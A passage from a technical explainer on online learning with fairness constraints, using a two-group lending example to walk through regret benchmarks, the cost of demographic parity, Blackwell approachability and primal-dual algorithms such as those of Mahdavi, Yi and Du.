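Suppose, as before, that 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. If 30% of applicants are in group A and 70% are in group B, 39% of all applicants would repay. A benchmark that approves people with probability equal to their score misjudges at least 38% of applicants, and rejecting everyone misjudges 39%. A rule that has the same information but only has to be fair in total could approve 30% of each group and misjudge 9%. So a lender can have zero regret against the every-round benchmark and still make almost as many mistakes as one that never lends.

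The lender itself faces the same difficulty if its hard violation must be sublinear. When applicants arrive one at a time, every approval in either group counts as a violation, so the lender must reject nearly everyone to keep the total sublinear.

Batches reduce this problem, because a rule that gives everyone the same score has no gap, whatever that score is. Rules that distinguish between applicants can still show gaps by chance, since each batch contains different people. For example, if a rule's scores have the same mean in both groups and a standard deviation of 0.2 within each, then with 100 applicants a day, split 30/70 between the groups, the gap in mean scores has a standard deviation of about 0.044 and exceeds the limit of 0.05 on a quarter of days. With 1,000 applicants a day, the rule still has about a 25% chance of exceeding the limit at least once in 1,000 days, and one breach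 disqualifies it. With 2,000 a day, that chance is negligible.

Large batches do not help when the applicants really differ from day to day. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 days in the lending example are balanced and one is an A day. The fixed rule that is fair every day must use x = 0.1 throughout because of that one day, and makes 9,000 mistakes. The rule with x = 1 makes none, and its average gap is 0.001. Before adopting this benchmark, a lender should therefore use past data to check how many mistakes the best rule that is fair every day would have made.

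### Random arrivals and the role of slack

The impossibility argument works because the learner can learn nothing about the second half of the run from the first. If each round's applicants are drawn independently from one fixed population, the learner can use early rounds to predict later ones and can compete with the best rule that is fair on average. Castiglioni and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose regret and violation are both of order √T/ρ, up to logarithmic factors.

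Here ρ is the slack, the largest margin by which a single rule can satisfy all the constraints. With random arrivals, the margin only has to hold on average. Slater's condition is the assumption that ρ is positive. For demographic parity in both directions, ρ cannot exceed the tolerance, because a rule that moves further below one limit moves closer to the other. A lender that demands a gap of exactly zero therefore has no slack. Castiglioni and colleagues still obtain regret and violation of order T^(3/4) in that case, if arrivals are random.

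The same algorithm also has a guarantee when an adversary chooses the constraints. Sublinear regret against the best rule that is fair in total is then impossible, but the learner still gets at least ρ/(1 + ρ) times that rule's reward, minus a sublinear term, and keeps its violation sublinear. The slack ρ is now the margin by which some rule satisfies the constraints in every round.

The algorithm has two phases.

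- **Play.** The learner pursues reward while paying a penalty for violations. It stops when the accumulated violation approaches the amount it could still work off in the remaining rounds.
- **Recovery.** The learner ignores reward and chooses only to satisfy the constraints, which reduces the total by about ρ per round.

For example, with a tolerance of 0.05 and 1,000 rounds left, a lender can offset a total of 50 in accumulated unfairness by rejecting everyone. If both rewards and constraints are random, then with high probability the learner never enters the recovery phase.

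For demographic parity, the guaranteed fraction is too small to be useful. With ρ = 0.05, it is 0.05/1.05, or under 5%. If the reward is the number of correct decisions, the lender in the earlier example can get 61% of decisions right with no violation by rejecting everyone. When people arrive one at a time, the guarantee falls to about 1.5%, because the weighted formula has to be scaled to fit the theorem's assumption that constraint values lie between −1 and 1. The theorem also requires ρ to be at least 2/T^(1/4), so ρ = 0.05 requires at least about 2.6 million rounds.

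Ratio rules leave more slack. Under the four-fifths rule, a lender that approves everyone meets both limits with a margin of 0.2, since 0.8 × 1 − 1 = −0.2. The guaranteed fraction is then one sixth, which is still lower than the fraction of decisions a coin flip would get right.

When the constraints are adversarial, the learner must also know a lower bound on ρ in advance, because a large margin in early rounds may shrink later. A lender that sets its own tolerance knows such a bound, since rejecting everyone always leaves a margin equal to the tolerance.

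### Benchmarks that must be fair within windows

Another option is to let the benchmark offset unfairness only over short periods. In *Cautious Regret Minimization*, Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) proposed using as the benchmark a fixed rule that satisfies the constraint over every window of K rounds. In the two-part run above, this benchmark must use x = 0, because any window inside the first half contains only A days. If A days and B days alternate and K = 2, it can use x = 1.

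The method of Liakopoulos and colleagues can keep both regret and violation at order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), according to *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For K = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, this is about 21,500 before constants, or about 0.02 per round on average. The bound becomes useless as K approaches T, which fits the impossibility result.

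Braverman and colleagues study a learner who faces a dilemma much like the lender's. The learner has T/2 units to spend over T rounds and can spend at most one unit per round. Each unit spent earns 1/2 in the first half, and either 1 or 0 in the second. The learner must therefore decide how much to spend in the first half before it knows whether the units it saves will earn more or nothing.

They solve this by excluding benchmarks that spend too unevenly. They measure unevenness by the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of spending that would have to shift to reach a steady pattern, multiplied by the number of rounds it would have to move. With T = 1,000, the distance from steady spending is 125,000 for a benchmark that spends its whole budget in the first half and 250 for one that spends every other round. If the benchmark may be at most a distance D from a steady pattern, their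 algorithm has regret of order √(T · log N) + √D, where N is the number of strategies it competes with. This is sublinear in T as long as D grows more slowly than T² and log N more slowly than T.

The benchmark may even use a different rule in each window, if its unfairness there stays within a proportional share of the budget. For windows of w rounds, regret is of order T/√w + √(wT), up to logarithmic factors, and Braverman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Shorter windows let the benchmark change its rule more often, while longer ones let it distribute its unfairness less evenly over time. The bound is smallest, at order T^(3/4), when w = √T.

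A lender could treat each day's gap as using up part of a fairness budget, but the theorem would not directly cover this setup. The amount used cannot be negative, so a gap in favour of B could not offset an earlier gap in favour of A. The proof also assumes that the reward in any round is at most a fixed multiple of the amount used. This assumption fails because, on a balanced day, the lender can make ten correct approvals without creating any gap.

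### Fairness penalties on the whole sequence

A designer can replace the fairness constraint with a penalty for unfairness in the loss, calculated once from the average over the whole run. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Regularized Online Optimization with Switching Costs*, proved that every online algorithm still has linear regret in the worst case when compared with the best sequence of decisions in hindsight, where the decision can change every round. This holds even though the decision maker sees each round's cost function before acting.

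The proof again uses a run with two halves. Take the cost

average of (x_t − c_t)² + |average of a_t · x_t|,

where the first term rewards staying close to a target c_t and the second penalises an unfair average. In the first half, both c_t and a_t are 1. In the second half, one of two things happens.

- **The unfairness can cancel.** The target stays at 1 and a_t becomes −1. The best sequence uses x = 1 throughout and has a cost of 0.
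- **The unfairness cannot cancel.** Both c_t and a_t become 0. The best sequence holds back to x = 0.5 in the first half and has a cost of 0.375.

If the learner's average x in the first half is below 0.75, the adversary lets the unfairness cancel, and otherwise it does not. Either way, the learner's average loss is at least about 1/32 above the best, so its total regret is at least about T/32. Li and colleagues show that, with slightly different numbers, the ratio of the learner's loss to the best loss can also grow in proportion to T.

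They restore a guarantee by restricting the benchmark, much as the windowed approaches do. They divide the run into frames of R rounds and compare the benchmark's fairness total in each frame with the average total across frames. These deviations must add up to at most δ. In the case where the unfairness cancels, the best sequence has unfairness +1 in every round of the first half and −1 in every round of the second, so its deviations add up to T and the restriction excludes it. If +1 and −1 alternate instead and R is even, the deviations are zero.

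The FairOBD algorithm replaces the unknown final average with a new target each round. It penalizes unfairness through a dual variable, which it adjusts according to how far the actual contribution was from the target. For a fixed frame length, total regret against the restricted benchmark is then of order T^(2/3) + δ, which is sublinear whenever δ is.

The paper also covers switching costs, which penalise changes from one round to the next. For a lender, this could be the cost of revising its credit policy. With switching costs, FairOBD guarantees only that its cost stays within a multiple of the benchmark's as T grows. That multiple is ½(1 + √(1 + 4β/μ)), where β is the weight on switching and μ measures how sharply the per-round cost curves. If β = 2μ, for example, the cost can be up to twice the benchmark's. No online algorithm can achieve a smaller multiple even without a fairness penalty,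 so the penalty does not make the multiple worse.

Li and colleagues tested FairOBD on the distribution of AI workloads among seven US data centres, with a penalty for the health damage from air pollution in the worst-affected region. Over 97 overlapping three-day sequences, its average total cost was between 237 and 248, depending on the learning rate, compared with 231 for the best decisions in hindsight and 299 for the next-best online method. Computing demand follows a daily cycle, and this kind of regularity keeps δ small. A lender's applicants may not be so regular. FairOBD also requires the round's cost function before each decision, which a lender does not have because it does not yet know who will repay.

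## How much accuracy the fairness requirement costs

A lender that does as well as its fair benchmark still earns less than one with no fairness requirement, because the benchmark itself gives up some profit. The full shortfall in total utility has two parts:

best unconstrained rule − learner = (best unconstrained rule − best fair rule) + (best fair rule − learner).

The first bracket is the benchmark cost. If applicants keep coming from the same population, this cost is a fixed amount per applicant, so the total grows in proportion to T. The second bracket is the learning cost, which is the regret from the earlier sections. A good algorithm keeps it sublinear in T, so the learning cost per applicant falls as more applicants arrive.

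### Two groups and two thresholds

Suppose groups A and B each make up half of the applicants. Repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. The lender knows each applicant's group and repayment probability p. A repaid loan gains 0.5 and a default loses 0.5, so approving an applicant earns p − 0.5 on average.

Without a fairness requirement, the lender approves everyone with p above 0.5, which is 50% of group A and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of group B, a gap of 0.125. The average utility per applicant is 0.125 in A, 0.056 in B and 0.0906 overall.

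To close the gap, the lender raises the threshold for A by s and lowers the one for B by s. The approval rate falls by s in A and rises by s/0.8 = 1.25s in B, so the gap becomes 0.125 − 2.25s. It reaches zero at s = 0.056, where the thresholds are 0.556 for A and 0.444 for B, and the approval rate is 44.4% in both groups.

This lowers utility by 0.0017 per applicant, or 1.9%. The loss is small because the decisions change only for applicants close to break-even. The lender now rejects 5.6% of group A, each of whom would have earned it at most 0.056, and accepts an extra 6.9% of group B, each of whom loses it at most 0.056. The share of wrong decisions rises from 26.9% to 27.2%.

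The two thresholds move equally far only because the groups are equally large. Suppose the lender maximises utility minus λ times the gap, where λ is the dual variable, a weight on unfairness. With γ_A and γ_B as the groups' shares of applicants, the best rule is then to

- approve someone from A if p ≥ 0.5 + λ/γ_A
- approve someone from B if p ≥ 0.5 − λ/γ_B.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) and *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) both give this form. They write the shift as λ/(2γ) because they count errors, and an error has twice the weight in their units.

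A smaller group's threshold shifts more because moving it changes fewer decisions. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) makes the same point. If B made up only 10% of applicants, exact parity would lower its threshold to 0.408 and raise A's only to 0.510. The accuracy loss would fall to 0.0006 per applicant.

### The dual variable as a price

With equal groups again, a lender that may keep a gap of δ pays (0.125 − δ)²/9 per applicant.

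| Permitted gap | Thresholds, A and B | Cost per applicant | Share of utility lost | Price λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.511 and 0.489 | 0.00007 | 0.1% | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.533 and 0.467 | 0.0006 | 0.7% | 0.017 |
| 0 | 0.556 and 0.444 | 0.0017 | 1.9% | 0.028 |

The last column is the slope of the utility loss, or the utility the lender would gain per unit of extra permitted gap. It equals the λ that produces the thresholds in the same row. At exact parity, the optimal dual variable λ* is 0.056 × 0.5 = 0.028.

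The accuracy loss grows as the permitted gap shrinks. Closing the first half of the gap accounts for a quarter of the total loss, and closing the second half accounts for the other three quarters. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, likewise find that the loss grows as the permitted disparity falls.

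The multiplier λ also limits how much a lender can gain by breaking the constraint. A lender with a signed violation of V can expect to beat the fair benchmark by at most λV. After 10,000 applicants, a violation of 100 therefore adds at most 2.8 to expected utility, compared with the benchmark's total of 889. If that lender's regret were −50, most of it would have to come from luck or a calculation error.

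As in the Monday and Tuesday example, a long-term constraint saves money only when the days differ. If the population is stable, a lender pays 0.0020 per applicant when it allows a gap of +0.05 on half the days and −0.05 on the other half, compared with 0.0017 when it keeps the gap at zero every day.

Now suppose that on every second day, repayment probabilities range from 0 to 1 in both groups. Daily parity reduces accuracy by an average of 0.0009 per applicant, with no loss on the days when the groups are identical. Parity over the whole run reduces it by 0.0005. The lender applies the same penalty on the gap between groups, 0.015, every day, so the thresholds are 0.529 for A and 0.471 for B even when the groups are identical. The loss is smaller because the lender treats equally creditworthy people differently on those days to offset a gap from other days.

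### Populations in which parity is expensive

The 1.9% figure depends on having many applicants near the threshold. In the first section's example, the lender knows exactly which 90 of the 200 applicants would repay, so nobody is near break-even. Parity then forces at least 30 mistakes. With the same gains and losses per loan, utility falls by one third, from 45 to 30, and λ* is 0.25.

The share of utility lost can reach 100%. Suppose two groups are the same size, 1% of group A is certain to repay, and everyone else in both groups is certain to default. If approval rates must be equal, every good loan in A requires a bad loan in B, so the best fair lender gains nothing. The loss is only 0.0025 per applicant, but that is all the utility available without the fairness requirement.

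*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) defines the price of fairness as this share for the worst possible population. Its fairness requirement is that the groups' mean credit scores be within α of each other after the lender's decisions. Scores rise after a repaid loan and fall after a default. For a single round of lending, the price approaches 100% as α goes to zero, even for groups with nearly identical score distributions.

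Jabbari and Wang prove that a lender can meet the fairness requirement over many rounds with little loss if scores tend to rise among the people it selects. In their simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, a policy that selected people for expected score growth narrowed the gap and earned more than one that maximised immediate profit. This result relies on loans changing later applicants' scores, whereas in the two-group example the lender's decisions don't change the population.

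A lender can estimate its own cost curve from past cases. The method of Sharma and colleagues needs only each person's group and estimated repayment probability:

1. Split the cases into two parts.
2. For a trial value of λ, use one part to estimate the group shares and hence the two thresholds.
3. Use the other part to estimate the error rate and the gap at those thresholds.
4. Raise λ if the gap is too large, lower it if the gap is too small, and repeat.

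On the Adult data, with probabilities from a logistic regression, this curve lay below the errors of three existing fair-learning methods at the same gap. A fourth method, MIFPO, often gave lower values, but it computes a looser lower bound. Sharma and colleagues' guarantees assume exact probabilities, so a lender with a poor repayment model will also get a poor estimate of the accuracy lost to the fairness requirement.

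### When learning costs more than fairness

Suppose the learning cost is exactly √T. In the two-group example, the benchmark cost is 0.0017T.

| Applicants | Learning cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 174 |
| 330,000 | 574 | 573 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,736 |

Learning causes the larger loss until about 330,000 applicants. This crossover point is sensitive to the size of both losses. If the loss from learning were 2√T instead of √T, the crossover would come at about 1.3 million applicants. In the example in which the lender loses a third of its utility, the benchmark loss is 0.075 per applicant and overtakes √T after fewer than 200 applicants.

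A lender without a fairness requirement also loses accuracy while learning, so the requirement accounts for only part of that loss, and that part can be small. *Improving fairness in online learning* (Giraud, 2023) gives a regret bound for a stable population that is proportional to 1 + λ*. When λ* is 0.028, the bound is less than 3% higher than when λ* is 0.

Learning can be harder under rules that apply in every round. Two papers measure this in contextual bandits, where the learner picks one of several options for each case and sees only that option's result. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) requires the learner to choose between options with equal probability until the data show which one is better. For linear rewards, this raises the best achievable regret from order log T to order log² T, where T is the number of rounds. For T = 10,000,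 log T is about 9 and log² T is about 85, before constant factors.

*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies a requirement that similar cases get similar chances. With d features, the requirement adds a term of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)) to the usual √T regret once d is at least 4. For ten features and 10,000 rounds, the extra term is about 3,600, compared with 100 for √T. The extra term arises because the learner has to learn the whole boundary between the options accurately to treat people near it consistently.

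### Blackwell approachability

The two-group example assumes that the lender knows every repayment probability and sees each applicant's group. In a harder case, an adversary chooses the labels and the lender learns the group only after deciding. Chzhen and colleagues (2021) use David Blackwell's 1956 theory to work out which goals an algorithm can still achieve in that case.

In each round, the learner's decision and the adversary's label produce a vector. One entry might be the round's regret against "approve everyone", and two others the groups' contributions to the gap. The target set contains all the average vectors the learner would accept. The set is approachable if the learner has a strategy that brings the average vector to the set, whatever the adversary does.

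Chzhen and colleagues assume that applicants' features and groups come from a fixed distribution, that the vectors are bounded, and that the target set is closed and convex. They prove that the set is approachable if and only if the following condition holds:

> For every rule by which the adversary might choose labels, the learner has a response whose expected vector lies in the target set.

The condition is necessary because an adversary that has a rule the learner cannot answer can use it in every round. The average vector then stays at least a fixed distance from the target, and the total shortfall grows in proportion to T.

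It is less obvious that the condition is sufficient, because the condition lets the learner respond to a known rule, while the real learner has to decide without knowing the rule.

1. Compute the average vector so far and the nearest point in the target set.
2. Take the direction from that point to the average, which is the direction of the current error.
3. Choose decision probabilities that keep the next vector's expected component in that direction as small as possible against the worst labels.

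If the learner knows the distribution of applicants, the distance to the target shrinks like 1/√T. Otherwise, the error in estimating the distribution adds to that distance. With a single continuous feature, this error typically falls only like T^(−1/5), so the total shortfall over T rounds can be of order T^(4/5). Giraud lists slow rates among the drawbacks of this approach, along with the computation needed to find the nearest point.

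### Which goals are compatible

The condition turns each question into a search for a labelling rule that the learner cannot answer.

| Goals | Achievable? |
|---|---|
| Calibration and demographic parity | Always |
| No regret within each group | If the features reveal the group, or if the group is irrelevant to payoffs and the adversary cannot see it; not in general |
| No regret overall and equal average payoffs | Not in general |
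| Calibration within each group and demographic parity | Only up to a trade-off |

Calibration means that forecasts match frequencies, so about 30% of applicants with a forecast of 0.3 repay. The learner picks its forecasts from N evenly spaced values, and a calibration error of up to 1/N is allowed. The learner can always achieve calibration and demographic parity together because they require so little accuracy. Whatever the labelling rule, it can give everyone the overall repayment rate as a forecast. If 39% of all applicants would repay, everyone gets a forecast of about 0.39. These forecasts are calibrated and have the same average in each group, but the lender can't use them to tell who would repay.

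No regret within each group means the learner does as well in each group as the best fixed decision for that group. Suppose everyone in A repays, everyone in B defaults, and the groups have identical features. The best fixed decisions, "approve" in A and "reject" in B, make no mistakes. A learner that can't see the group and approves each applicant with probability q wrongly rejects a fraction 1 − q of group A and wrongly approves a fraction q of group B, so its two error rates add to 1. If it could see the group, it could run a separate algorithm for each one.

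Requiring equal average payoffs across groups can conflict even with low ordinary regret. If every applicant is more likely to default than to repay, low regret forces the learner to reject everyone. The adversary can make default certain for feature values that are more common in one group and only 55% likely for all other values. The learner is then right more often in the first group, so the average payoffs are unequal.

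How much the learner's accuracy can differ between the two groups depends on the total variation distance between their feature distributions. This is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall into any one set of feature values. The distance is 0 if the features carry no information about group membership and 1 if they fully reveal it. At a distance of 0.6, accuracy differs between the groups by 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27.

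### The frontier between calibration and parity

For calibration within each group under demographic parity, Chzhen and colleagues derive how much of one the learner must give up for the other. They measure parity by the gap δ in average forecasts, and they sum the calibration errors of both groups. The smallest total error that the learner can guarantee depends on whether labels may depend directly on the group or only through the features. For a total variation distance D and any δ between 0 and D, it is

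- 1 − δ if the labels may depend directly on the group
- D − δ if they may depend only on the features.

Both formulas are exact up to 1/N. With D = 0.6, they give these values:

| Permitted gap δ | Error if labels may depend on the group | Error if labels depend only on features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the middle column, the adversary makes everyone in one group repay and everyone in the other default. If the learner must give both groups the same average forecast, it can do no better than forecasting 0.5 for everyone, an error of 0.5 in each group. Allowing a gap between the average forecasts helps only where the features give some indication of an applicant's group. An error of 0.4 remains at δ = 0.6 because the groups' features overlap by 0.4.

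In the right-hand column, the adversary gives positive labels to the feature values that are more common in one group, so the groups' repayment rates differ by 0.6. The learner can forecast these labels from the features, but calibrated forecasts would also have a gap of 0.6. The learner can reduce the gap only by making forecasts that are wrong on average in at least one group.

The same reasoning gives a bound for milder cases. If the groups' repayment rates differ by r, the two calibration errors add up to at least r − δ. In the two-group example, the rates are 50% and 40%, so equal average forecasts (δ = 0) require a total error of at least 0.1. The frontier's figures are much higher because it covers the worst labels an adversary could choose, and Giraud calls the frontier pessimistic for that reason.

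Decisions can satisfy demographic parity without distorting the forecasts. The lender in the two-group example keeps accurate probabilities for everyone and gets equal approval rates by using a different threshold for each group. This requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision, information that the learner in Chzhen and colleagues' setting is not given.

### Combining rules that are already fair

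A lender might hope to avoid these conflicts by choosing only among fair rules. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*. Their learner follows one of several experts, or prediction rules, in each round, and each expert is fair on its own. If applicants came from one fixed population, the learner could find the best expert and stay with it, and its decisions would also be fair.

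When an adversary chooses the sequence of applicants, a learner cannot guarantee low regret together with equalized odds, or even with equal opportunity. Blum and colleagues prove this first for a learner that ignores groups. In their example, one expert rejects everyone, and the other is wrong about slightly more than 25% of applicants, whatever their group or label. The two groups are the same size. Half of group A would repay throughout the run, while in group B everyone defaults in the first half and everyone repays in the second.

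The expert that rejects everyone is wrong for only 25% of applicants in the first half, so the learner must follow it to keep regret low. In the second half, that expert is wrong for 75% of applicants, and the learner must switch.

| Creditworthy applicants rejected | First half | Second half | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Group B | none apply | 25% | 25% |

Half of each group would repay over the whole run, and each expert rejects the same share of creditworthy people in both groups. The learner's rejection rates for creditworthy people still differ by 37.5 percentage points between the groups, because all the creditworthy people in group B apply after the learner has switched experts.

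Letting the learner use group membership does not always solve the problem. Blum and colleagues construct a second case, in which an adversary watches the learner and makes someone in group A creditworthy only when the learner is almost certain to reject them. If A makes up 30% of applicants, the gap in wrongful rejections can be about 28 percentage points. But this construction guarantees only about one creditworthy person per 10,000 applicants from A, and the proof does not cover groups of equal size with equally common labels. This case is also much less like ordinary lending than the first, which needs only a change in when people apply.

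The learner can preserve equalized error rates, meaning the same share of wrong decisions in both groups, counting wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections together. It runs a separate copy of the multiplicative weights algorithm for each group. Each copy gives every expert a weight, reduces the weight after each mistake, and follows experts with probability proportional to their weights. Its error rate ends up neither much higher nor much lower than the best expert's. Since each expert has the same error rate in both groups, the two copies end up with similar error rates. With ten experts, the proof requires about 33,000 applicants from each group to limit the gap to five percentage points.

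Both parts of this design matter. A single shared copy can fail badly if the groups take turns:

1. Group A applies, and expert 1 is always right.
2. Group B applies, and expert 2 is always right.
3. Group A applies, and expert 2 is always right.
4. Group B applies, and expert 1 is always right.

Expert 2 is always wrong when expert 1 is right, and vice versa, and both have an error rate of 50% in each group. The shared algorithm quickly learns which expert to follow while group A is applying, but then follows the wrong one for almost all of group B's applicants. Its error rate is near zero in A and near 100% in B, although its overall regret is low.

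Error rates can also differ between groups when each group has its own copy of a more adaptive algorithm, one that competes with a benchmark that switches experts during the run. If the best expert changes only once in group B but unpredictably in group A, such an algorithm makes almost no mistakes in B and is wrong half the time in A. Multiplicative weights keeps the error rates equal in this case by making more mistakes in B than the more adaptive algorithm would.

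A classifier with equal error rates across groups can also discriminate blatantly. Blum and colleagues give the example of a college where half the applicants in each group are qualified. An admissions officer who accepts everyone from one group and nobody from the other makes the wrong decision for 50% of the applicants in each group.

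## Running a classifier with a fairness weight that adjusts itself

In the two-group example, the best fair rule maximises utility minus 0.028 times the gap. A lender cannot calculate that weight, λ, before seeing any applicants. The primal-dual method finds it during the run by raising λ after rounds that favour group A and lowering it after rounds that favour group B. Most algorithms for long-term fairness constraints are versions of this method.

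### Two updates per round

After round t, the lender knows the loss f_t and the constraint function g_t. It then updates the classifier's parameters x and the dual variable λ:

1. x_{t+1} = x_t − α × (slope of f_t + λ_t × slope of g_t), with both slopes taken at x_t
2. λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + μ · g_t(x_t))

The step sizes α and μ control how fast the classifier's parameters and the fairness weight change. If the new parameters fall outside the permitted range, the lender uses the nearest permitted values.

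The first line is ordinary gradient descent on loss plus λ times unfairness. For example, suppose a classifier has a single parameter, with step size α = 0.1 and λ = 0.04. If the slope of the loss is −0.30 and the slope of unfairness is 2, raising the parameter reduces the loss but increases unfairness. The combined slope is −0.30 + 0.04 × 2 = −0.22, so the parameter rises by 0.022, compared with 0.030 without the fairness term. With these slopes, the parameter falls if λ exceeds 0.15.

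The second line uses only the measured gap. Here are four rounds with μ = 0.1 and λ starting at zero:

| Round | Gap g_t | Sum of gaps so far | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.035 |

In every row, the sum of the gaps is λ/μ. The two can differ only when the maximum in the second line replaces a negative number with zero. If an earlier round had a gap of −0.10, for example, λ would have stayed at zero, and the four rounds would still have taken it to 0.035. The true sum would then be 0.25, below λ/μ = 0.35. In general,

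total signed violation ≤ λ/μ,

where λ is the value after the last round. To bound the violation, it is therefore enough to show that λ stays small.

### Why a fixed penalty fails

Mahdavi and colleagues introduced this approach for long-term constraints after showing that a simpler one fails. The simpler method runs gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty with a fixed weight. They proved that for any fixed weight, there are losses and a constraint for which either the regret or the violation grows in proportion to T.

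The earlier lending examples show how this happens. In the two-group example, a weight of 0.028 closes the gap, while a weight of 0.017 leaves a gap of 0.05 in every round, or 500 after 10,000 rounds. A cautious lender might therefore choose 0.1. But in the example where the lender knows exactly who would repay, closing the gap lowers utility by 0.25 per unit of gap. A weight of 0.1 is then too small to change any decision, and the full gap of 0.3 adds up to 3,000 after 10,000 rounds.

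A weight that is too high can also reduce accuracy more than necessary. If the penalty is λ times the signed gap, a weight of 0.04 in the two-group example produces a gap of −0.055 and an accuracy loss of 0.0036 per applicant, compared with 0.0017 for exact parity. The excess loss adds up to regret proportional to T.

With the second update, the lender doesn't need to know which population it faces. If μ = 0.1 and the gap stays at 0.3, λ rises by 0.03 each round and passes 0.25 after nine rounds.

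### How the regret proof works

The proof tracks the distance between the classifier's parameters x_t and those of a benchmark u that satisfies the constraint in every round. We write s_t for the combined slope in the first update.

1. Expanding the square of the new distance gives ‖x_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖x_t − u‖² − 2α s_t · (x_t − u) + α²‖s_t‖².
2. If loss and constraint are convex, the tangent inequality from the first section gives s_t · (x_t − u) ≥ f_t(x_t) − f_t(u) + λ_t g_t(x_t) − λ_t g_t(u). The last term can be dropped because g_t(u) ≤ 0.
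3. Squaring the second update gives λ_{t+1}² ≤ λ_t² + 2μ λ_t g_t(x_t) + μ² g_t(x_t)².

The product λ_t g_t(x_t) appears in both of the last two steps. Eliminating it and summing over all rounds gives

regret + λ²/(2μ) ≤ R²/(2α) + (α/2) Σ‖s_t‖² + (μ/2) Σ g_t(x_t)²,

where R is the largest distance between two permitted parameter settings and λ is again the final weight.

If λ never exceeds some constant, the slopes are also bounded. Setting α = μ = 1/√T then makes the right side, and therefore the regret, of order √T. The violation is at most λ/μ, so it is also of order √T.

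Without a bound on λ, the inequality gives a weaker guarantee. Regret can be negative, because an unfair classifier may beat the fair benchmark by up to some amount F in each round. λ²/(2μ) can then be as large as about FT, so λ can be of order T^(1/4) and λ/μ of order T^(3/4).

One complication is that the slopes s_t contain λ_t, so a large weight also makes the right side large. Mahdavi and colleagues solve this by subtracting a small multiple of λ² from the function whose slopes they follow. This shrinks the weight slightly in every round, by a fraction of order 1/T, and cancels the terms that λ_t adds to the right side. The λ/μ argument no longer applies exactly, but their proof still gives regret of order √T and violation of order T^(3/4).

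### The first three bounds

Mahdavi and colleagues proved three pairs of bounds, all for constraints that are fixed and known in advance. The last column leaves out constant factors.

| Version | Regret | Signed violation | For T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | √T | T^(3/4) | 100 and 1,000 |
| Tightened constraint | T^(3/4) | none | 1,000 and 0 |
| Linear constraints | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 464 and 464 |

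The second version runs the basic algorithm with the stricter constraint g ≤ −γ, where γ = b/T^(1/4) for a suitable constant b. The algorithm may exceed this stricter limit by a total of up to bT^(3/4). The margin also adds up to γT = bT^(3/4), so the original constraint holds in total over the run. However, the benchmark must now meet the stricter constraint too, which increases its loss by an amount of order γT, provided that the constraint function is not too flat at its boundary.

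This version cannot hold the gap at exactly zero in both directions, because no rule meets both limits with a margin. A lender with a tolerance has to check that the margin γ is smaller than the tolerance. For T = 10,000, γ is 0.1b, so a tolerance of 0.05 is enough only if b is below 0.5.

The third version replaces gradient descent with the mirror prox method, which takes a trial step, computes the gradients there and uses them for the actual step. Of the fairness constraints discussed so far, the constraint on the gap in mean linear scores suits this method best because it is linear and, if the groups' average features are known and do not change, also fixed.

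### Trading regret against hard violation

The basic method can meet its target by offsetting unfair rounds with rounds that have slack. Yi and colleagues prevent this by replacing g with its positive part, max(0, g), in both updates. The weight then rises after a violation and never falls. In the four rounds above, it would end at 0.040 instead of 0.035.

Their algorithm has a parameter c between 0 and 1, with regret of order T^max(c, 1−c) and hard violation of order T^((1−c)/2). For T = 10,000 and without constants, this gives:

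| c | Regret | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 631 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 1.6 |

Values below 0.5 make both bounds worse, so the useful values lie between 0.5 and 1. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the violation by a factor of 2.5 and raises the regret by a factor of more than 6.

At c = 0.5, the hard violation is of order T^(1/4), far below the √T that chance alone produces in a lender's measured gap. This is possible because the constraint is again one fixed function, known in advance and free of sampling noise. The result does not apply to a lender whose g_t is computed from each day's applicants.

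If the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, both bounds fall to order log T, and the lender also does not need to know T.

Yi and colleagues note that when Slater's condition holds, an algorithm by Yu and Neely (2020) keeps the signed violation below a constant for any T, while its regret stays at √T. Slater's condition requires a rule that makes the constraint strictly negative, and a clipped constraint is never negative. Yi and colleagues could not find a way to prove a constant bound for their own method.

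In simulations of 5,000 rounds with random linear constraints, averaged over 1,000 runs, their algorithm had a slightly smaller hard violation than Yu and Neely's and a much smaller one than Mahdavi and colleagues'. Its total loss was also lower.

### LoTFair and its two weights

Du and colleagues designed LoTFair for a constraint that changes every round and that the lender sees only after deciding. They released it in 2024 and published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2025.

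LoTFair has one weight for each direction of the gap:

- λ₁ ← max(0, λ₁ + μ g_t), which grows when the lender favours group A
- λ₂ ← max(0, λ₂ − μ g_t), which grows when the lender favours group B.

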